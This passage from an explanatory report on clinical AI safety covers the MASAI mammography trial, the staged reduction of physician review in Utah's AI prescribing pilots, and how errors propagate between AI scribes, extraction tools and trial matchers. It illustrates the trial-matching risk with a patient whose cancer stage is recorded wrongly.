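| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading, and it did. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, although Lund University presents the result as fewer missed cancers. The trial more firmly supports the conclusion that radiologists did much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

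The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031) and comes mostly from additional cancers found at screening. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Lund University says they were mostly small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many belong to each group.

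MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the software's mistakes. If the software gave a visible cancer a low score, one radiologist looked at the scan instead of two, and may have seen no mark on the cancer. The NHS readers did badly in much the same situation. Radiologists in MASAI may also have missed some of these cancers, but the group screened with the software did at least as well overall as the group with two readers for every scan.

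MASAI's result is hard to apply to tools that have only one reviewer. In MASAI, a low risk score removed the second reader but never the first. Using risk scores to decide which outputs a hospital's only reviewer sees would be flag-only review, which MASAI did not test. Its result therefore can't justify flag-only review for case-sorting tools in other fields, such as the trial matcher MSK-MATCH. A closer equivalent would keep one reviewer for every case and add a second for the riskiest, which would take more staff time instead of less.

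### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah's pilots reduce review as evidence about a tool accumulates. In Nolla Health's acne pilot, described earlier, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, while HealthDay reports weekly reviews and monthly spot-checks.

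The pilot covers a task where mistakes should do limited harm. The app can choose from eight creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne, and it refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours and must also report how often its physicians agree with the app.

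Physicians who check only a sample will still miss most wrong prescriptions. The table is based on three assumptions: the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check a random 10% of them, and they recognise every error they see.

| Error rate | Wrong prescriptions | Expected in the sample | Never reviewed | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 59% |
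| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 35% |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 12% |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 45 | Under 1% |

At a 2% error rate, if physicians catch only 80% of the errors they see, they will find an average of 1.6 of the 20 wrong prescriptions and miss 18.4. Checking the same share weekly instead of monthly doesn't change these totals, but the company can notice a new fault sooner.

The sample's main use is to detect a rise in the error rate, but a sample of 100 is not very good for this. Suppose the usual rate is 2% and the company investigates whenever it finds five or more errors in a month's sample. It would raise a false alarm in about one month in twenty. If the true rate rose to 5%, the company would notice in only a little over half of months, so it could well take two or three months to discover the rise.

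Physicians could find more errors by checking the prescriptions the app rates as least certain. If the least certain 10% contained 40% of the errors, physicians would see 8 of the 20 wrong prescriptions, instead of the 2 expected in a random 10%. But they would never see the errors in prescriptions the app rated as more certain. Their results would also overstate the app's error rate, so they would still need a random sample to measure it.

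The earlier stages have a different weakness. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and each patient receives one, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 contain no errors. If the physicians catch only 40% of errors, the chance that they notice none rises to 45%. Careless review therefore makes the app look safer and strengthens the case for reducing review further. Planting some known errors among the prescriptions would show how many the physicians catch.

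Utah's older pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals before they go out for the first 250 patients, and after they go out for the next 1,000. Physicians then check 5–10% each month. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme was already operating safely. That argument depends on physicians catching the software's errors, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

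The first five months of results look reassuring but have the same problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician had found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it.

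The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, not those the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful only if the clinicians decide before they see the software's recommendation. Otherwise, some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

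The results suggest that the software is cautious. It passed 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary renewals.

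The plan for later stages may also be changing. The state's April letter describes clinician review soon after each prescription in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases. If so, physicians would review renewals for about 100 of the next 1,000 patients, although the agreement called for review of all of them. At a 2% error rate, about 18 wrong renewals would go unreviewed.

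TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals now that physicians have judged some referrals unnecessary. That would be convenient for patients, but the software would then approve cases it used to refer to a physician, and its record on easier cases would be a poor guide to its error rate on the new ones. After such a change, a staged design would need to return to full review for at least those cases.

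## How does one tool's error reach other tools?

A physician who reviews a prescription checks one output from one tool. When tools read each other's output, an error the physician misses stays in the record, and later tools use it. By then the error often looks more reliable, because nothing marks it as a draft, a guess or a gap.

### How a draft becomes a fact

A doctor can correct an AI scribe's draft, but once the doctor signs it, the text looks like the doctor's own findings. Togunwa and Platt argue that clinicians often accept a draft as "the note" unless an error is glaring. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite error rates of about 1–3% for AI scribes and 7–11% for older dictation software. The scribes' errors can be harder to notice, since a scribe may describe an examination that never took place or leave out a symptom. Topaz and colleagues' example of harm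 involves the older software, which turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow" and led to an unnecessary procedure.

Structured fields can omit a tool's uncertainty. Suppose an extraction tool estimates a 55% chance of metastasis for one patient and 99% for another, and the hospital stores anything above 50% as "yes", so both patients get the same entry. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 45 of every 100 patients like the first have a wrong "yes", and a downstream tool receives the same entry for them as for patients like the second.

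Data fields can also turn an omission into a negative finding. In *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that reads prostate scans, a language model reads clinic letters and records diabetes as true, false or no value. A letter that doesn't mention diabetes is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. If a downstream tool accepts only yes or no and treats a blank as "no", it will treat the patient as not having diabetes. A blank can also mean the software failed, because the researchers will code every extracted variable as missing for patients whose documents the model can't process.

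One wrong entry can reach every tool that reads it, and Togunwa and Platt note that errors in notes can also affect billing and registries. Correcting the entry later doesn't correct outputs already based on it. Downstream users may not know how often the entries are wrong. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) points out that the team that validates an extraction tool usually isn't the one that analyses its output, and that the validation data rarely accompany the extracted dataset.

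An error can look confirmed once it has been copied into other notes. Suppose a summary tool reads "III" in the invented patient's stage field and writes "stage III lung cancer" in a new note. The record then has several entries that agree, and the newest is more recent than her biopsy. An extraction tool that uses the latest note would extract the wrong stage again. Doctors already cause the same problem when they copy old notes forward, but Togunwa and Platt suggest that AI errors may be more uniform across patients and harder to notice.

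### The chain formula

A common way to estimate the risk from linked tools is to multiply their accuracies. If three stages have error rates e1, e2 and e3, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is:

1 − (1 − e1)(1 − e2)(1 − e3)

If three stages are each 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, apply this formula to a discharge summary that three language models assess in turn, for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. They present the 39% as an illustration of the size of the risk.

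The 39% is the chance of an error somewhere in the chain, not the chance that the final output is wrong. In Li's example, a wrong verdict on clarity doesn't make the verdict on medication safety wrong. The table shows how much the figure depends on other assumptions when each stage errs in 15% of cases.

| Assumption | Cases with at least one error that matters and remains |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 39% |
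| All three stages err on the same cases | 15% |
| No two stages err on the same case | 45% |
| Errors are independent, but two-thirds are harmless | 14% |
| Errors are independent, but a reviewer catches 80% at each stage | 9% |

Tools tend to err on the same cases when they use similar models or read the same incomplete notes. Li and colleagues write that such correlation raises the 39% figure, but by their formula, the correlation they assume lowers it to about 19%. Correlation is still a danger, because a second tool that makes the same mistake can't expose the first tool's error.

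Whether an error is harmless depends on how the information is used. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) classes an error as clinically significant if a clinician who relied on it would be expected to manage the patient differently. By that test, a biopsy date wrong by one day is usually harmless, though it could affect a tool that counts days since a procedure.

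A more useful measure is propagation, the rise in a downstream tool's error rate when the upstream output is wrong. If the downstream tool errs in a share c of cases with correct input and a share w with wrong input, propagation is w − c. If the upstream tool is wrong in a share u of cases, the downstream tool's overall error rate, D, is:

D = c + u(w − c)

For example, suppose a trial matcher errs for 10% of patients whose stage is correct and 60% of those whose stage is wrong. If the extraction tool gets 15% of stages wrong, the matcher errs for 17.5% of patients, which is 7.5 percentage points more than if every stage were correct.

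*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, reports these quantities for a pipeline outside medicine. A later step's error rate was 31.4% when the earlier output was clean and 47.5% when it was faulty, so propagation was about 16 points. But only about 16% of the later step's errors followed faulty input, because faulty input was uncommon. By the formula, perfecting the earlier steps would have lowered the overall error rate by only about 2 points. Some of the 16-point difference may also come from difficult cases that cause errors at every step. An experiment can avoid this problem by putting a known error into the input and changing nothing else.

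### Unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran such an experiment on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a critical care database that predates the use of language models to write notes. They tested seven models as readers, asking each to write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

For each patient, Liu and colleagues chose a diagnosis that didn't appear in the record. A second model reworded a passage from a doctor's or nurse's note without changing its meaning, to make a control version of the record. It then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an open possibility, for instance as "suspected", so the two versions differed only in the added diagnosis. They counted the error as carried forward if the diagnosis appeared in the reader's summary of the altered record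 but not in its summary of the control.

The main reader, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, carried forward 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 32.4%) and 16.1% of those that rarely do (10.9 to 22.2%). This difference could be due to chance. The team scored six of the seven readers on this test, excluding the model that wrote the additions and judged the summaries.

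| Reader | Related diagnoses carried forward | Unrelated diagnoses carried forward | Rated accuracy on original records (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two most accurate readers carried forward the most errors, and the least accurate carried forward the fewest, possibly because a reader that uses more of the record also picks up more of its errors. Readers had instructions to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty in them, so a reader that repeated a "suspected" illness was doing as instructed. A more accurate reader may therefore do little to stop errors from spreading.

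The readers almost always preserved the uncertainty, stating the added diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. But an extraction tool that later had to fill in a yes-or-no field from the summary could record the possible diagnosis as definite.

The rates also depend on how the error is written. When a different model wrote the additions, the main reader carried forward only 10.2% of related diagnoses and 8.3% of unrelated ones. That model's additions were typically five or six words long, compared with 16 for the first model's. When additions from the two models were similar in length, the reader carried them forward at similar rates.

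Standard quality scores didn't detect the added diagnoses. Liu and colleagues scored summaries of the altered and control records by their similarity to the doctor's own summary and by a language model's ratings. Only two of 70 comparisons between the two groups showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One extra diagnosis hardly changes the score for a whole document, so a hospital that monitored only average quality would probably miss the problem.

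A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which one came from the altered record, and agreed with the model that judged them on 22. However, the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be truly unsupported, and most of the other ten to be reasonable given the record. The main rates therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might properly have considered. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. (Seven in 14 isn't an estimate of how often this happens, because the team deliberately chose pairs so that the diagnosis had carried forward in half of them.)

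A second experiment tested whether AI text that looks accurate can do harm as it accumulates. The team inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records and compared the results with those from records padded to the same length with copied human text or boilerplate. All seven readers produced summaries less similar to the doctor's when AI summaries made up a quarter of the record than when copied text made up the same share. When the share was half, a language model rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied text.

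That effect is modest, about half as large as the normal variation between two summaries from the same reader. AI wording didn't cause it, since copied notes that a model had only reworded had almost no effect. With the AI summaries, the reader wrote longer summaries and included more claims that weren't in the doctor's summary. Few of the extra claims contradicted it, so some may have been true but unimportant.

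The team had to create the AI text and insert it into old records. These lack the mix of human and AI writing found in hospitals now, but they do provide a version free of AI text for comparison. The results show what happens once an unsupported diagnosis is in a note, but not how often scribes put one there. Each inserted summary drew only on the original notes, so errors could not build up over several rounds as they might in a real record.

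### Interpreter errors in AI-drafted notes

People also introduce errors at the start of the chain. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five medical visits in Spanish and English and wrote 20 mistakes into the interpreter's lines. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, clinician and interpreter, and two commercial AI scribes drafted notes from the recordings. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of the 20 mistakes, and the other's repeated 12.

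| Interpreter's mistake | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Replaced something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All mistakes | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Mistakes in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mistakes in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The recordings contained the original words as well as the interpretation, so a scribe could sometimes recover what the speaker had said. When a parent said in Spanish that a child wheezed and the interpreter left it out, scribe A still recorded the wheezing. Both scribes did much better with the clinician's words, which were in English. Better handling of English could explain part of this difference, but Rabotin and colleagues note that it doesn't explain cases such as the wheezing.

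A note can be correct even when the patient heard the wrong instruction. In one visit, the clinician recommended two tablets of a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, as the clinician had intended, so anyone reading them would find nothing wrong.

Some notes also recorded that a patient denied a symptom the interpreter had never asked about. In one case, a clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes stated that the patient had neither. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as carried forward, because the notes recorded a negative answer to a question the patient never heard. Without these cases, the totals would have been 9 and 11.

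Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to estimate how often this happens in clinics, and the products date from August 2025. The study also reports no comparison with correctly interpreted visits. Scribes sometimes omit details on their own, so a few of the omissions may be unrelated to the interpreter.

### Why later errors are harder to detect

An error may become harder to recognise as tools rework it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this in financial analysis, where the correct figures are easy to establish. Four language-model agents worked in sequence, each receiving only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar changed 346 of the figures that the first agent had extracted from company filings. They then checked each stage for the errors, using a program that compared numbers with the source documents and GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct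 figures.

| Stage | Agent's task | GPT-4o detected | Number-matching program detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| 2 | Calculate changes and ratios | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| 3 | Write the report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | Check the report for consistency | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In one example, the first agent reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply problems, and the fourth approves the explanation because it is consistent. By then, a reader would have to reverse the calculation to find the original mistake.

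At the end, neither method detected 23.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text. In a separate test without any checks, only about 61% of the wrong figures were still in the final report. The decline in detection may therefore overstate how much harder the errors became to detect.

Medical records have the advantage that the source usually remains available. A coordinator who sees the patient in this example on a list for a stage III trial can still open her biopsy report. But the coordinator has little reason to check it, because "stage III" is an ordinary entry and matches the trial.

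### Training on AI-written records

Errors can also reach future tools if developers train them on records that contain AI text. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real chest X-ray reports, had it write new reports, and trained the next model only on those. They repeated this for four generations. Each model started from the same pretrained version, so the later models got worse because of the reports they were trained on, not because of repeated training.

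Rare findings are affected most, because a model that mentions them slightly too rarely leaves fewer examples for the next model to learn from. If each generation mentioned a finding 70% as often as the reports it learned from, a finding in 1% of real reports would appear in only 0.24% of generated reports after four generations. In the experiment with a text-only model, masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports.

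The decline also occurred in a second kind of model that He and colleagues trained, which always received real X-rays but learned from the previous generation's reports. The rate at which it reported no acute findings when the X-ray showed serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and its vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. The overall direction is more reliable than the individual figures because the paper is inconsistent on some details. For example, it reports in one place that detection of collapsed lungs fell to 30% and in another that it rose to 95%.

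This was close to a worst case, because no model after the first generation was trained on human-written reports. Hospitals will continue to have human-written text, and clinicians will correct some AI drafts. When He and colleagues made 25% of the training reports real, the final text-only model was far better at predicting the wording of real reports. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 8.2, compared with 211.5 when it was trained only on AI reports and about 5.4 for the original model. But the vocabulary was still very small, and generating more AI reports didn't help. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50–75% of the data may need to be real, but the proportion probably depends on the model and task. Most of their text experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

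### How tools change each other's data

A tool can distort later data without recording anything false. If it predicts a complication and doctors prevent it, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. A new model trained on that record may learn that the warning signs are less dangerous than they are.

In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated how one tool's error reaches other tools, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results.

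| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it on the new data | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

HealthDay also reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90% when they measured the first two losses. If a model with 80% specificity lost 39% of that specificity, false alarms would rise from 20 to 51 in every 100 patients who survive.

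In the second scenario, the kidney model affects the death model only by changing what happens to patients, not by sending it an output, so this isn't propagation as defined above. The third scenario can occur without retraining. If doctors treat a patient because of the kidney model's warning, the death model's earlier prediction is out of date, and Mount Sinai notes that collecting fresh data for every prediction may be costly or impractical. These are simulations, so the size of the losses depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how well the treatment works.

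A harmful model can look accurate, just as a good model can look inaccurate when clinicians prevent the outcomes it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, developers retrain the model, and it predicts 0% survival for similar patients. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save them, the new data can't show this because none of them received ECMO.

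van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that ordinary accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. In their example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, and decides to limit it to patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. They die even sooner, and the model becomes better at separating patients who live longer from those who don't. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, but that is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment doesn't establish benefit.

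Developers already have to consider such effects. GPs in Scotland could see the third version of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions while researchers developed the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the possibility that GPs' responses to the old score affected the data for the new one. One tool's influence is difficult to separate from another's. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* includes a scenario in which other AI tools prompt treatment for patients whom the monitored model didn't flag. If the treatment works, those patients stay well, and the model's failure to flag them looks correct.

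## How do wrong inputs distort patient-trial matching?

A wrong entry in a patient's record is especially harmful in trial matching because failing a single criterion rules the patient out of a trial. A matcher also checks the same entry against every trial it considers, so one error can exclude the patient from many trials.

### The steps of a matcher

*TrialMatchAI* (Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that matches cancer patients to trials and can run on a hospital's own machines. The table follows the tool's steps.

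| Step | What the software does | What a mistake affects |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | Finds diseases, drugs, genes and procedures in the patient's record and converts them to standard terms | Every trial considered for that patient |
| Parse criteria | Splits each trial's entry rules into separate inclusion and exclusion criteria | Every patient considered for that trial |
| Retrieve trials | Picks a few hundred candidates by keyword and by similarity of meaning | A suitable trial can drop out before the software has judged any criterion |
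| Judge criteria | Decides whether the patient meets each one, with "unclear" and "irrelevant" as further options | The verdict on one trial |
| Combine and rank | Turns the judgements into a score for each trial and sorts the list | A suitable trial can fall below the point where staff stop reading |

On two public sets of test patients, a search that retrieved about 500 of more than 26,000 trials found around 90% of the relevant ones. The other 10% never reached the judging step. Experts who checked 950 individual judgements agreed with 89% to 98% of them, depending on the type of judgement.

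Some newer matchers replace part of this process with formal logic. In *SATIR*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate the patient's record and the trials' criteria into logical statements. A database query then finds the trials whose conditions the patient satisfies. They prove that the query returns every match the logical statements allow, but the proof doesn't cover the translation. If the translated record lists a stage IV patient as stage III, the query, working correctly, will leave out every stage IV trial. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar matcher and reports that most of the matcher's remaining errors arise in the translation.

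Other tools may also use the extracted facts. *PRomop* (2026) describes a system in which three programs read the same summary of each patient. One matches patients to trials, one analyses groups of patients, and one compares treatment with standard care.

### The eligibility rule

A patient is eligible for a trial if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) state this rule formally and say that the clinical experts who make the final selection follow it strictly.

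The rule turns small errors into wrongful exclusions. Suppose a trial has n criteria, the matcher judges each one correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent. The chance that an eligible patient passes is then:

aⁿ

If a trial has 20 criteria and the matcher judges each with 97% accuracy, with independent errors, it judges all 20 correctly for 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of eligible patients. It wrongly excludes the other 46%.

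| Accuracy on each criterion | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 30 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

If errors were independent, TrialGPT's 87.3% accuracy per criterion would give only about a 7% chance of judging every criterion correctly for a trial with 20 criteria. That prediction is too pessimistic for TrialGPT, which ranks trials by a combined score, so a single failed criterion need not remove a trial from its list.

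The matcher accepts ineligible patients much less often than it rejects eligible ones. A patient who fails exactly one criterion passes only if the matcher misjudges that criterion and gets the other 19 right, which happens about 1.7% of the time (0.03 × 0.97¹⁹). There can still be many wrong proposals, because more patients narrowly miss a trial than qualify for it. If a hospital had 100 eligible patients and 2,000 who failed exactly one criterion, the matcher would propose about 54 of the eligible patients and 34 of the ineligible ones.

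A hospital could loosen its prescreening rule to let through patients with one failed criterion. In the same example, 88% of eligible patients would then pass instead of 54%. But 57% of patients who truly fail one criterion would also pass, and staff would have to check them all.

Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, warn that requiring a perfect match excludes many patients who may be eligible in practice. They cite a study in which giving more weight to important criteria produced better matches. This weighting probably helps with errors in minor criteria, but it wouldn't help with a wrong cancer stage, because any sensible weighting would treat stage as important.

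If a patient's record doesn't mention something a trial requires, a strict matcher excludes the patient, but it lets the patient through if the record doesn't mention something the trial forbids. Software can fill these gaps with assumptions, but *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) says that its matcher may assume too much when a record is sparse, and still calls for people to review the results.

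### When errors are not independent

Real matchers seem to lose fewer eligible patients than the formula predicts. Ghosh and colleagues cite a matcher for stroke trials with an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.91 on individual criteria and 0.81 on whole trials. Morrison and colleagues cite one for surgical cancer trials that agreed with human raters on 96.7% of criteria and got 90.7% of eligible patient-trial matches right. If its errors were independent, accuracy would fall that far after three criteria, and cancer trials usually have many more.

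The likely explanation is that errors cluster in certain patients. In the example with 20 criteria and 97% accuracy on each, the share of eligible patients who pass could range from 40%, if no patient has more than one error, to 97%, if all the errors fall on the same 3% of patients.

A more realistic case lies between the two. Suppose 80% of patients have good records, on which the matcher gets 99% of criteria right, and 20% have incomplete or confusing records, on which it gets 89% right. The average is still 97%, but 67% of eligible patients now pass instead of 54%. The matcher passes 82% of eligible patients with good records and only 10% of those with poor ones. Clustering the errors therefore lets more eligible patients pass overall, but concentrates the wrongful exclusions among patients with poor records.

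Errors can also cluster across trials, which is worse for the patient. If five trials suit someone and the matcher has a 46% chance of wrongly excluding them from each, the chance of losing all five is only about 2% when the errors are independent. But if the errors come from one wrong fact that all five trials check, the patient loses all five together.

### What happens to the patient with the wrong stage

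Most lung cancer trials have requirements for cancer stage, which software often gets wrong. *A Comparison of Data Processing Methods To Support Patient Matching* (Pini, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supplying data to a trial-matching tool from the company Tempus. Among 41 lung cancer patients whose stage human staff had established, structured fields in the health record gave the correct stage for 16 (39%), an older text-processing method for 27 (66%), and a language-model agent for 30 (73%). These figures count a missing stage as wrong. For breast cancer, the agent got 35 of 36 stages right. All the methods that used the health record were good at identifying the type of cancer, so a matching tool may look for trials for the right cancer but the wrong stage.

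The invented patient has stage IV lung cancer, but her stage field contains "III". Suppose her hospital is running five stage IV trials that suit her and four stage III trials. The matcher marks "stage IV or metastatic disease" as not met in all five stage IV trials and excludes her from them. It marks the stage criterion as met in the four stage III trials and, since she meets their other criteria, proposes all four.

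A research coordinator then opens her record to check the proposed trials. The biopsy report shows that the cancer has reached her liver, so the coordinator correctly rejects all four stage III trials. Every decision the hospital can see is now right. But the coordinator never sees the five stage IV trials, because this is flag-only review and the matcher did not propose them. Those trials will stay hidden unless someone also corrects the stage field and runs the matcher again.

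The patient's oncologist knows her true cancer stage and could refer her to a trial directly, but only if the oncologist knows about the trial. A hospital that relies on a matching tool may take an empty list to mean that no trial suits her.

The loss can also become permanent. She needs treatment soon and starts standard chemotherapy, but many trials accept only people who have had no earlier treatment for metastatic disease. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports that two of the centres it studied specifically instruct their matchers to check both the stage and the number of earlier treatments. If someone corrects her stage a month later, a matcher with those instructions would still exclude her from such trials, correctly this time, because she has already had chemotherapy.

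A blank field might have harmed her less than a wrong one. The matcher in *PRomop* classes each trial as eligible, potential or ineligible, and if her stage were missing, it could reasonably class a trial as potential, which a person might then check. But this depends on the design. Zhou and colleagues' system is designed on the assumption that a record will mention any important fact about a patient, so if hers didn't mention metastasis, the system could treat her as having none.

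A matcher that reads her notes as well as the field might find the biopsy. It would then have two conflicting stages and would need to favour the biopsy, which is the better evidence. Choosing the value that appears most often would give the wrong answer if "stage III" had already been copied into other notes.

### Where matchers go wrong

The largest failure analysis comes from an evaluation of 3,804 patients with advanced cancer. Language models extracted facts from the patients' records, and a separate knowledge graph, which links medical terms and encodes the trials' rules, decided whether the patients matched a trial. Massive Bio (2026) built the system, and two of its co-founders, Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and Selin Kurnaz, co-wrote the study. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 84%, so the system missed about one in six suitable matches.

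CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) gives the study's breakdown of errors.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about time, such as vague or inconsistent dates | 32% |
| Missing structured data | 28% |
| Ambiguous or negated statements | 18% |
| Misread text in scanned documents | 12% |
| Terms that did not correspond to the knowledge graph | 10% |

Missing data and misread scans, which together caused 40% of the errors, are faults in the input. Many of the errors about time probably are too, since a matcher can't work out how long ago a treatment ended if the record gives no reliable date. Better reasoning by the matcher would therefore not fix a large share of the errors. CancerNetwork also reports that missing data often caused the system to overlook eligible patients whose records implied, but didn't state, that they met a criterion.

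Researchers from Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic built SATIR, and their analysis separates errors on the patient's side from those on the trial's side. They compared SATIR with TrialGPT on 59 synthetic patients and looked at 74 cases in which TrialGPT had found a suitable trial that SATIR missed. They set aside 17 where the model judging the results was wrong or the answer was unclear. In the remaining 57:

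- 14 came from mistranslating the patient's record
- 13 came from mistranslating the trial's criteria
- 8 came from handling vague evidence badly
- 6 came from handling missing evidence badly
- 16 had other causes, including deliberate limits on what the system tries to do

In one case, the system interpreted "over 15 years" as excluding a patient who was exactly 15. In another, a trial required major depressive disorder and the record listed only "depressive disorder", so the system left the trial out. Stanford's *Failure Case Analysis* adds that the system sometimes reversed the meaning of an exclusion criterion, or excluded a patient because a note didn't mention a condition.

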